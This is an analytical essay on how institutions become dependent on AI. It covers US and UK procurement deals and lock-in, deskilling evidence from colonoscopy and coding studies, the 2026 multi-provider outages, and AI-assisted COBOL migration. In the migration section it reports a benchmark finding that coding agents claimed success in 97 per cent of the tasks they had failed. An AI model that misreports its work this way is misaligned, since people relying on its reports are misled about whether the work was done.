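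Will's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (2026) describes OpenAI's new deal. Agencies pay for what they use, at half the usual rate, and OpenAI waives its monthly fee of $15 per user. Suppose 4,500 of the benefits agency's staff each use $5 worth of the assistant a month at full price, and the other 500 each use $200 worth. The agency would pay $735,000 a year after the discount. If 500 of the light users became heavy users, the annual bill would rise to $1.32 million. Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) quotes a warning from Forrester analyst Tracy Woo that a few power users can account for a disproportionate share of costs.

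GSA describes the OpenAI terms as more than two years of "stable, discounted pricing", but the deal fixes a percentage discount from a list price that OpenAI sets. Agencies' main protection is that a higher list price would also drive away OpenAI's commercial customers.

Bargain prices have ended at two of the three suppliers, but it is too early to say that the suppliers are exploiting locked-in agencies. The new prices are below the commercial ones, and an agency that never tried ChatGPT gets the same discount as one that has used it for a year. A supplier exploiting lock-in would charge existing customers more than new ones. The rise from almost nothing doesn't show lock-in either, because prices also rise this way when an ordinary free trial ends. What agencies did as the deals ran out is more informative than the prices.

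### The health department's no-bid award

The Department of Health and Human Services gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. On 19 October 2026, 12 days before Anthropic's cheap deal was due to end, the department gave notice that it intended to award Anthropic a contract without competition. Alder (2026), in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, reports that the department called this a limited award for "continuity of services" while it prepared a competition that several suppliers could win. The department argued that only Claude could meet its needs, including chat, drafting, summarising and data analysis.

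Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Alder that the notice appeared to be an admission of dependence. Tillipman thought the list described fairly general chatbot services, so it was hard to accept that only one company could supply them. Tillipman also said that avoiding a painful change does not normally justify skipping competition.

The department's own record supports Tillipman. The Food and Drug Administration, part of the department, had started moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini earlier in the year, after the government banned Anthropic. Gemini also cost 47 cents an agency when the department published its notice. That offer was then due to end in mid-November, so it was a poor reason to move a whole workforce, and staff may have preferred Claude. But the department gave continuity as its reason, which suggests switching costs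 mattered.

Part of those costs came from the purchasing system. GSA's Laura Stanton said OneGov's AI deals began because agencies wanted to try new technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". An agency can therefore start using a model without a long competition, but it will need one to choose a different model. If it doesn't begin that competition during the trial, it will probably have to renew even if it dislikes the price.

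### Security approval and GenAI.mil

A supplier can't compete for an agency's work until its product has security approval. AI that runs in the cloud usually first needs authorisation under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), according to JD Supra. The agency must then authorise the system for its own use.

Even large developers wait for FedRAMP authorisation. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) reports about 500 federal, state and local organisations as users. The company's government product has FedRAMP's High authorisation, but its ordinary business product was still going through the process for the lower Moderate level in October 2026. Agencies can also reach Claude through Amazon's and Google's approved clouds, which lets a model developer rely partly on a bigger company's approval. GSA did not sign its first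 direct OneGov contract with a small business until October 2026, according to Konkel's *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (2026).

FedRAMP reduces lock-in between approved products but increases it when the alternative is unapproved. Agencies can reuse much of the security review for an approved supplier, which lowers switching costs. If the new product is unapproved, the agency has to wait, however good the product is.

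By the end of July 2025, the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But Anthropic's Claude was the only model known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks, so the other three contracts gave the department little protection there against dependence on Anthropic.

The Pentagon has since added suppliers on its unclassified side too. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a website where military and civilian staff can use commercial AI, with Google's Gemini as the first model. Within about two months it had announced that Grok and ChatGPT would join. Staff who only want a memo summarised can switch chatbots with little effort, so s is low. It will rise if the Pentagon lets staff build agents there with stored memories and approval rules that work with only one developer's model.

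Smaller companies have also benefited from the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals began calling start-ups such as Smack Technologies, which has 19 employees. Demand also jumped for Second Front, which helps companies qualify for secure military networks. This suggests that the approval process was holding start-ups back more than a lack of interested buyers was.

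### What the rules require

The main federal rule on lock-in is M-25-22, a memorandum from the White House budget office. In it, Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, the office's director, sets out what agencies have to do at each stage of a purchase:

| Stage | Protection against lock-in | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Market research | Try products in realistic conditions and look for obstacles to leaving | Should |
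| Request for bids | Ask for knowledge transfer, portable data and models, clear licences and open pricing | Should |
| Contract | Include terms that stop switching from becoming too expensive | Must, where applicable |
| Contract | Secure the right to test the system regularly, with data the supplier can't see | Must |
| End of contract | Agree how to transfer data and other assets | Should |

A footnote in the memorandum suggests favouring suppliers that avoid minimum spending and exclusive discounts. The new OpenAI and Anthropic deals have no minimum spend, which is consistent with this suggestion. The memorandum does not forbid $1 trials.

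M-25-22 covers only part of the problem. It exempts national security systems and intelligence agencies, so it didn't cover the classified work in which the Pentagon had relied on Claude alone. It applies to requests for bids issued from 30 September 2025 and to later renewals, and GSA announced the first OpenAI deal eight weeks before that date. "Model portability" means little when an agency rents a closed model, because the supplier won't hand over the weights, though the agency can take its documents, prompts, test cases and any code written under the contract. The EU Data Act puts duties on suppliers directly, whereas M-25-22 gives agencies instructions on what to negotiate.

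GSA tried to go further in March 2026 with a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have required suppliers to use open, standard data formats and APIs to prevent lock-in, according to a law firm's note, *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. Contractors would also have had to give 30 days' notice before adding or materially changing a service provider (Holland & Knight, 2026). Industry objected strongly. A June revision limited how much a supplier could owe for decommissioning its product and gave it a chance to fix faults before losing a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

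The final version of the GSA clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a policy for new contracts, ahead of a formal regulation. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the government's right to run automated tests on a model and to suspend its use at any time. Suppliers have seven days to report changes that materially weaken safeguards or performance. The article mentions no duty to make data or prompts portable, so the clause may not help agencies switch suppliers. Under M-25-22, agencies must still negotiate portability terms themselves.

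The clause does make the contractor liable for decommissioning costs if the government terminates an order for cause, but only up to 25 per cent of the order's value. Suppose the benefits agency cancelled its $735,000 order for cause and removing the assistant cost $300,000. The supplier would owe at most $183,750, and the agency would have to pay the remaining $116,250 as well as the cost of the replacement.

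### Britain's free agreements

The British government has made looser arrangements, including an agreement with Google Cloud announced in July 2025. The company offered free technical help and training for up to 100,000 civil servants by 2030. Ministers presented the deal partly as a way out of older lock-in, since Google would help public bodies leave "ball and chain" contracts for outdated systems. Campaigners told the Guardian that the deal was "dangerously naive", and critics worried that public data could end up on American companies' servers.

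The government signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI later that month and had signed one with Anthropic in February. Neither is legally binding or commits the government to buy anything, so it can still choose other suppliers. But neither fixes later prices or gives public bodies an enforceable right to move their data. Free training ties civil servants to Google more if it covers Google's own tools than if it teaches skills that are useful with any model, such as checking an AI's answers.

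### The government's power as a buyer

Central purchasing may also make agencies less dependent on any one supplier. The benefits agency alone has little influence over OpenAI, but GSA negotiates for the whole federal government and says its AI deals have widened access for about 3.5 million employees. GSA could make portable prompts and logs a condition of every deal, as its March draft partly did. It also runs USAi, a site that gives agencies access to several developers' models, though no longer for free.

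GSA's clearest success so far has been on price. It estimates the savings from its AI deals at $1.4 billion, or $400 per employee. That is more than twice what ChatGPT used to cost per year, so the total presumably counts several products for the same people. A discount saves money only if the agency would otherwise have paid full price, and few agencies would have bought three assistants for every employee.

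The right to test AI products could be more valuable to agencies than the discounts. Under M-25-22, agencies run independent evaluations using their own data, which they withhold from the supplier. An agency can reuse that data to test any later product, as the insurer can with its archive of claims, so it would already have done much of the preparation for a switch. But the memorandum provides no money for this work, and an agency on a $1 trial has little reason to start it.

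Central purchasing power can also work against agencies. Some of the dispute over GSA's clause was political. In Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to the government's right to assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase officials could use to exclude a supplier they dislike. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026) records that when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, GSA ended the company's OneGov deal and removed it from USAi and from GSA's main purchasing schedule. Civilian agencies lost their central route to Claude because of a dispute over weapons and surveillance that did not involve them.

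The deal was in force again by September. In October, Anthropic reported that weekly users of its government product had risen about eightfold since February, so the ban interrupted agencies' use of Claude but did not end their demand for it.

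## Can an institution go back to doing the work without AI?

An institution can become more dependent on AI even as switching between models gets easier. Suppose an insurer's gateway sends claims to a second AI provider whenever the first one fails. The insurer's claims handlers always have a recommendation, so they never have to assess a burst-pipe claim from the documents alone. After several years, most of them may no longer be able to do so.

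*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why operators can struggle to take over an industrial plant when the computer running it fails. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may be no better than an inexperienced one. The process has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual. Operators also need time to work out the plant's state. Those who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for it.

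People who learned the job before automation can draw on those skills for a while, but their successors may never acquire them, because such skills develop only through use. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, since they give people the least practice. The insurer's gateway similarly reduces provider dependence by making interruptions rarer, but staff then get less practice, which increases task dependence unless the insurer arranges practice in some other way.

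### What the insurer would have to rebuild

The insurer receives 200,000 claims a year, or about 800 on each of 250 working days. Suppose a handler can check 40 of the model's recommendations a day but assess only 16 claims a day unaided. The insurer then needs 20 handlers with the model and 50 without it. If it has let the other 30 go and loses AI altogether, the remaining 20 will settle 320 claims a day, and the backlog will grow by 480 a day.

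It may also have lost skills, procedures and software. The times below are assumptions for this insurer:

| What the insurer has lost | Time to rebuild | What would make it slower |
|---|---|---|
| Skill of handlers who once did the work | Weeks | Many years without practice |
| 30 handlers | 6 months to hire and train | Few experienced people to train them |
| Written procedures | 1 month | Nobody remembers the reasons for the old rules |
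| Older claims software | Days with a working copy, up to a year without | Expired licences, or records that only the new system can read |

The insurer can't do all of this at once, because new handlers need written procedures to learn from and working software to practise on. Even if everything else were ready, a six-month wait for staff would leave 60,000 claims unsettled.

There is little evidence on how long such a recovery takes. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes Tapani Rinta-Kahila's 2018 study of accountants who lost a non-AI automated accounting system after relying on it for more than ten years. They had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The Pentagon staff who returned to Excel in 2026 were better placed to recover, since they had used Claude for two years at most.

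Some companies reverse AI-related job cuts before they lose the skills to do the work. According to the essay *where will call center workers go*, a few well-known firms dismissed call-centre staff and rehired them shortly afterwards. Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision even sooner. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and told the staff they could keep their jobs. The reversal was fairly easy because only weeks had passed, so the bank could still identify the 45 staff and they remembered how to do the work.

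### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

The best-known evidence on individual skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The centres introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether AI was used, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

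In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent among the 648 patients they examined without AI. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

Critics doubt that AI was the cause. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled between the two periods, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. The number rose mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Osmani also questions whether such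 experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, since they may only have changed their habits.

The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had any AI. If AI helps and nothing else changed, the rate should have risen. Perhaps the heavier workload or a different mix of patients lowered detection both with and without AI, or perhaps AI made doctors less attentive even when it was on. The difference is also small enough to be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors who work unaided in those trials also use AI on other days.

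Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through about 5,000 colonoscopies and recorded how many patients had at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
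| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group was clearly better or worse than before. The apparent gain in the top row almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. But only six of the doctors were experienced, so the study can't rule out a fall of about five points for that group. That would be nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study, although the two studies counted different things.

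Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors did their unaided examinations in the same weeks as the assisted ones, while the Norwegian doctors had given up AI completely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, an institution should worry more about the first few days without AI than about a long period without it, because its staff would recover with practice.

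There is also some evidence that doctors gain skill after AI is introduced. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection rates held steady after AI was introduced, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal, but doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. A recent review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

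### People who never learned to work without AI

All the Polish doctors had learned their job before AI arrived, so their results don't address Bainbridge's concern about the next generation. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials and found that AI helped trainees and less-experienced doctors detect more adenomas. Its priority question for future research was how training with AI affects these doctors' later work without it.

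Experiments outside medicine suggest that people learn less when AI does part of the work. Lenharo reports a trial in which Anthropic researchers gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI users did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors, the skill a person most needs when checking an AI's code.

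In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants who had AI for 12 problems solved more of them than a control group, but did worse on the next three problems without it and skipped more. More people dropped out of the control group, which may have inflated the difference in that experiment. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and their scores with AI overestimated their later scores without it. Those who put more effort into solving the puzzles themselves gained more skill.

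These experiments measured performance soon after people had used AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results don't establish a lasting loss of skill. It also cites a study of high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI lowered pupils' performance when they later worked without it, but an AI tutor designed to support learning largely avoided this harm. How an institution uses AI may matter as much as whether it does. A trainee handler who assesses each claim before seeing the model's recommendation should learn more than one who only approves it.

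Some lost skills may not be worth keeping. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, who once worried that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Now, 15 to 20 years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. This argument works when the new technology can handle its own failures, but it is less convincing if a rented model can become unavailable overnight or if researchers discover a dangerous fault that all current models share.

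### Jobs and students as indirect signs

Employment figures are easier to collect than measurements of skill. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that global call-centre employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. AI could also create some of these jobs. The economist Emma Harrington, quoted in Fortune (2026), thinks AI translation makes it easier for countries to trade labour. The Philippine industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

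A fall of 5.3 per cent would still leave most of the world's call-centre workers in place, but a headcount doesn't measure what people can do. A company could keep its whole staff but have them approve replies written by AI, which would make it less able to work without AI even though its headcount stayed the same. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer-service, sales or office jobs, so an employer might be able to hire some of them back.

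University enrolment could affect the supply of skilled people later. The number of undergraduates studying computer and information science in the United States fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. Over two years, these programmes lost 18 per cent of their undergraduates and 27 per cent of their graduate students. If the decline continues, institutions may struggle to find people who can maintain older software or repair a harness without AI. But this year's new undergraduates won't finish until about 2030, the field had been growing unusually fast, and students may return if the job market improves. The figures also cover only computing students, so they don't help predict the supply of claims handlers.

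### The outages of September 2026

According to Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed together on 3 September 2026, which is unusual, although outages at a single AI provider are common. Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) gives the times in Slovenia. Anthropic's models slowed sharply at 15:23 and recovered at 18:16. Grok had problems for about two hours from 15:45, and OpenAI had problems from 16:43 to 18:55. Google's Gemini was also disrupted.

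An institution with contracts at both Anthropic and OpenAI therefore could not depend on either for 93 minutes. If each provider had problems 0.5 per cent of the time, or about 44 hours a year, and their failures were independent, they would overlap for only about 13 minutes a year. The September overlap alone was about seven times that. The failures may have had a common cause, or customers leaving one service may have overloaded the next. In either case, an institution that multiplies the two failure rates together will overestimate the protection it gets from a second supplier.

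*Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India. These counts don't measure how many institutions stopped work, or whether their staff switched models, worked by hand or waited. Monitor remarked that, surprisingly, the world did not stop. Many offices can wait three hours. The insurer, for example, would have carried about 300 claims over to the next day, and few customers would have noticed. A hospital has less time. Tanner quotes Eric Poon of Duke Health, who told a New York conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable".

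The June suspension of two Claude models lasted much longer, almost three weeks, but customers could use other models. Neither event forced institutions to work without any AI for weeks, so neither gives much idea of how well they would cope.

### What financial regulators require

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to have an exit plan for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The plan must let them stop using the service without disrupting their business or harming their service to customers, and they must test and review it periodically. Most of these firms must also test their continuity plans at least once a year. An AI model that an insurer rents to settle claims would very probably come under these rules.

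DORA's exit rule allows an institution to plan to move the service to another provider or bring it back in-house. A second AI supplier can therefore satisfy the rule, and it is a fallback if the first goes bankrupt or triples its price, but it does not prepare the institution to work without AI. An insurer with Anthropic as its main supplier and OpenAI as its backup would have met the rule and still had no reliable model for 93 minutes in September. Bringing the service in-house could mean running an open-weight model, which would keep working during other companies' outages. But if researchers found a fault common to all large language models, the insurer would have to stop using that model too.

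British regulators require banks and insurers to set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each important service, and to show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. This is closer to a test of manual fallback if the scenarios include losing every model. A firm that tests only the loss of its main supplier may learn that its gateway works well, but not whether its staff could do the work manually.

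### A timed exercise without the AI

The insurer could test its manual fallback by switching off every model for a day, including the backup. Its 20 handlers would work through archived claims for which it already knows the correct payment. The insurer should score both volume and errors, because people can work faster by taking less care. At 16 claims each, the handlers would finish 320, enough to measure an error rate of around 5 per cent to within about 2.4 percentage points. The day's 800 live claims would have to wait, but they are only 0.4 per cent of the year's total.

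Write D for the number of claims that arrive each day, V for the number staff can settle unaided, e for the share they get wrong and B for the largest backlog the insurer can accept. The share of demand it can handle correctly is

V(1 − e)/D

and, if V is less than D, the number of working days until it reaches the limit is

B/(D − V)

If handlers get 6 per cent of the claims wrong, the insurer can meet about 38 per cent of demand (320 × 0.94/800). Its backlog would reach the limit of 5,000 unsettled claims in a little over ten working days. Hiring and training 30 people takes six months, so this insurer could not go back to manual work without help. It might borrow staff who have handled claims before from other departments, or settle urgent claims first and let the rest wait.

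Results with the model switched on can't replace this exercise, since Wu and colleagues found that assisted scores overestimate unaided ones. In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI off. Bainbridge had similarly suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. If each of the insurer's handlers worked unaided for one day in 20, settling 16 claims that day instead of 40, the insurer would lose 3 per cent of its capacity. This would maintain the handlers' skills, but it would not replace the 30 people who had left.

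The insurer should also calculate separate scores for handlers who once did the work by hand and those who joined after it adopted the model. If the newer handlers do much worse, the insurer will become less able to fall back on manual work as the longer-serving handlers leave, even if this year's combined score is good enough.

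## Do AI models become fixed in place the way old software did?

An institution that can't return to manual work has to keep some system running, and four US agencies still rely on at least one that is more than 50 years old. In *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists the 11 federal systems most in need of replacement. Their median age is 41 years. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of the ten systems on a similar list from 2019. GAO was looking for the worst cases, so most government software is presumably younger.

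### Why old software lasts

Much of the difficulty comes from undocumented rules. COBOL, a business programming language from 1959, supports more than 40 per cent of online banking systems, according to OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*. OpenAI adds that such software is hard to modernise because the documents may be incomplete, the original developers may have left, and important business rules may survive only in the code. Suppose the insurer keeps its policy records in a COBOL program from 1985 that adds 14 days to the claims deadline in one county. A court settlement after a flood required the extra days, but nobody remembers this.

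Other systems also come to rely on behaviour that no programmer intended. The insurer's old program happens to list payments in order of policy number because it once stored its data on magnetic tape. The insurer's accounting software, written ten years later, works only if payments arrive in that order. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after the engineer Hyrum Wright. Once a system has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have somebody depending on it, even if the documentation doesn't promise that behaviour.

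People who can untangle such programs are becoming scarce, and changing over is risky even with their help. The switching cost S includes the expected loss qL, where q is the probability that the new system fails at the changeover and L is the loss if it does. A 5 per cent chance of a failure that would cost the insurer 5 million adds 250,000 to S, more than four times the whole cost of changing AI provider.

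### The Individual Master File

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, keeps its authoritative record of individual taxpayers' accounts in a system called the Individual Master File. The system dates from the 1960s and runs on COBOL and assembly code, an even older way of programming. Virtually all other IRS systems depend on its output, directly or indirectly, according to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025). The IRS began replacing it in 2009 and had spent $2 billion on the work by September 2024, but the planned dates kept moving:

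| When | The IRS's plan |
|---|---|
| Originally | Replace selected functions by 2014 |
| October 2021 | Replace those functions by 2023 and the whole system by 2030 |
| January 2023 | No completion date |
| September 2024 | Replace the whole system by fiscal year 2028 |
| March 2025 | Work paused while the agency reconsiders its priorities |

Competing priorities added to the technical difficulty. The IRS lost its 2030 target date because it had suspended two essential projects and moved their staff to higher-priority work, according to GAO's *IRS Needs to Complete Modernization Plans and Fully Address Cloud Computing Requirements*. Replacing an old system is rarely the most urgent task in any one year while that system still processes tax returns.

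The IRS also postponed its switch to a new processing engine until after the 2025 filing season. A watchdog estimated that the delay could cost up to $70 million, according to Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024). The agency collects about $13 billion a day on average, so paying that much to avoid a failure in its busiest months may well have been sensible. But the same reasoning will apply before every future filing season unless the IRS can make the switch less risky.

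### How AI models differ

| | Individual Master File | Rented AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides when it ends | The IRS, which can keep postponing | The provider |
| How staff give it instructions | COBOL and assembly code | Ordinary language |
| Substitutes | None ready-made | Several similar models |
| Whether staff can find the rules it follows | Yes, by reading the code, though slowly | No, because nobody can read them off the weights |
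| Same answer to the same input | Yes | Not always |
| What a replacement has to do | Calculate the same tax | Do the job as well or better |

The most important difference is who decides when the system ends. The IRS has been able to postpone replacing its old software for more than 15 years, whereas a provider may give the insurer 60 days to switch models. An institution with a frozen model can postpone too. The standard for a replacement is also lower. A new model doesn't need to reproduce the old one's draft letters word for word, and the insurer would prefer that it not repeat the old one's mistakes.

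The AI model is less well documented than the old software. Suppose the insurer's model tends to add a note to its draft when a plumber's invoice has no date, although nobody asked it to. The fraud team starts searching the drafts for these notes. The next model recommends the right payments but doesn't add the notes. The regression tests compare only payments, so the new model passes, and the only sign of the change is that the fraud team sees fewer suspicious invoices.

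Few users seem to have tests that would catch this, since hardly any of the programmers in Kim's study mentioned testing when they changed models. The IRS keeps its old system because it can't be sure of reproducing the system's undocumented behaviour, whereas the insurer has to give up its old model whether or not it knows what that model did for it.

### Can AI do the migration?

Sobrado (2026), in *AI Just Broke Vendor Lock-in*, argues that AI now does the tedious work of migration, so customers can negotiate harder with their vendors. The insurer, for example, budgeted 18,000 for the engineering needed to change AI provider. If a coding agent did nine-tenths of that work, rewriting the code, prompts and connectors, S would fall from 60,000 to 43,800. A saving of 4,000 a month would cover that in 11 months instead of 15, so even the insurer that plans to scrap its claims system in a year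 should switch. If AI also halved the cost of retesting, the saving would cover S in nine months.

Moving old software to a new language is a harder test, and the results depend heavily on the software's size. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) describes two small models, trained specially on COBOL, that translated 81 and 84 per cent of test tasks into working Java at the first attempt. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026) gave four AI coding agents whole projects to convert. Their average pass rate was 91.3 per cent on projects with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but 15.3 per cent on those with more than 50,000.

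Those results date from the first months of 2026, and models have improved a good deal since. In October Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), an independent test, had models rewrite 30 programs from one modern language into four others, and ten COBOL programs into Java. It scored them on tests that the models never saw. The modern programs count for three-quarters of the overall score and COBOL for a quarter, so the COBOL column below follows from the other two scores:

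| Model | Overall | Modern languages | COBOL to Java (calculated) | Cost per program | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.8% | 69.8% | 70% | $46.40 | 3 h 20 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7% | 67.5% | 68% | $44.36 | 59 min |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 65.1% | 63.5% | 70% | $6.51 | 1 h 36 min |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.6% | 37.5% | 70% | $0.94 | 1 h 45 min |

By this calculation, more than 20 models score almost exactly 70 per cent on COBOL and none scores higher, although their scores on modern languages range from 17 to 70 per cent. Vals AI has since revised the test suites, and something in the old ones probably prevented every model from exceeding 70 per cent. If so, AI can already translate small, self-contained COBOL programs almost perfectly, in a couple of hours and for as little as a dollar.

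The results on modern languages are less reassuring, because an institution needs a program that passes all its tests. GPT-6 Astra passed at least half the tests in 89 of the 120 conversions, but Vals AI credits only Claude Fable 5 with reproducing any of these programs completely, which it did in six cases.

Companies that sell coding agents report limits too. Cognition (2026) distinguishes batch jobs, such as overnight settlements, from live transactions. An agent can rerun a batch job until its output matches the old program's. Cognition estimates that these jobs make up 30 to 50 per cent of COBOL migrations. In live systems, the business logic is intertwined with decades of stored data, and there are no clean pairs of inputs and outputs to compare. In April, Cognition considered autonomous migration of these systems beyond what agents could do. In *Legacy-Bench*, a test by another vendor,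 Factory, models from the spring of 2026 solved between 16.9 and 42.5 per cent of tasks involving old code. Agents reported success in 97 per cent of the cases they failed.

Someone therefore has to check the result. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) describes the ideal solution as a mathematical proof that the two programs are equivalent. Human experts can review the code in detail but can't keep up with large volumes. AI graders can handle the volume but often lack enough knowledge of the IBM software that surrounds COBOL programs. *FreshBrew* (2025) treats a test suite that exercises most of the code as the best available check when there is no formal specification. Old systems whose rules survive only in the code are unlikely to have such a test suite.

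AI can also save time before translation begins. *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I* (Kalohia, 2026) describes using AI to work out what 3.4 million lines of old code were for, and reports that the analysis went 3.2 to 3.3 times faster. If analysis takes 30 per cent of a project's time, that shortens the whole project by about a fifth. To save much more, AI would have to speed up testing and the changeover as well.

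The research firm Gartner forecast in June that more than 70 per cent of the mainframe exit projects begun in 2026 would miss their intended benefits because companies overestimate generative AI (Davison, 2026, *Overestimating GenAI will see mainframe exit projects fail*). A project that misses its intended benefits can still get a company off its mainframe, and the forecast came before the models that lead the October test. None of these tests or forecasts measures how many errors remain in a large live system after its changeover, which is what the IRS would most need to know.

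### Code that nobody on the staff understands

Suppose a coding agent moves the insurer's 1985 COBOL program to Java over a weekend. The new code passes every test, but nobody on the staff has read it. The COBOL program had experts until they retired, but the Java code has never had any. When the insurer wants to change the code five years later, it will need AI again.

That is a mild form of lock-in as long as several companies sell capable coding models. Any of these models can read Java, so the insurer isn't tied to the one that wrote the program. Its provider dependence falls, though its task dependence rises. If the kind of analysis Kalohia describes works well, AI may also leave the insurer with a better description of its software than it has had for decades.

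Approving changes is harder, because the code doesn't contain the reasons for its rules. An AI model can find the rule that adds 14 days to one county's deadline, but neither the model nor the staff can determine whether deleting it would breach a court settlement. Losses can also accumulate over several migrations. If the program has 200 such rules and each migration drops 1 per cent of the remaining ones without anyone noticing, about ten will be gone after five migrations.

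A company that chooses a coding model by its test results alone may make this worse. Vals AI rates code separately for readability, documentation, structure and style, and the models that pass the most tests don't always write the best-rated code. The insurer could ask the agent to list every rule it finds and write a test for each. An employee would still have to record why each rule exists, preferably before the last person who knows retires.

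### Which layer could harden?

The harness most resembles old software, especially the code that reads the model's output and passes it to other systems. The provider makes the insurer replace the model every year or so, but the insurer can keep a harness it owns, as the Pentagon kept Maven when it dropped Claude. Programmers add an exception to the harness whenever something goes wrong, and the payment, accounting and fraud systems come to depend on what it sends them, much as other IRS systems depend on the Individual Master File.

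Prompts could become hard to change too. After five years, the insurer's instructions might run to 40 pages, and nobody may know why page three repeats the rule about the excess. But anyone can read a prompt, and the insurer can delete a line, rerun its old claims and see what changes.

If a harness were hardening, meaning it was getting more difficult to change, each change of model would cost more than the last. If the insurer's upgrades cost 25,000 this year, 35,000 next year and 50,000 the year after, for similar steps between versions, the model is unlikely to be the cause. Kim found the opposite trend, with repairs getting faster, but mostly in small projects, so a large company's harness could still be hardening. Stronger evidence would be an institution that turns down a model it knows to be better, or pays to keep a retired one running, because it is afraid to change the surrounding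 code.

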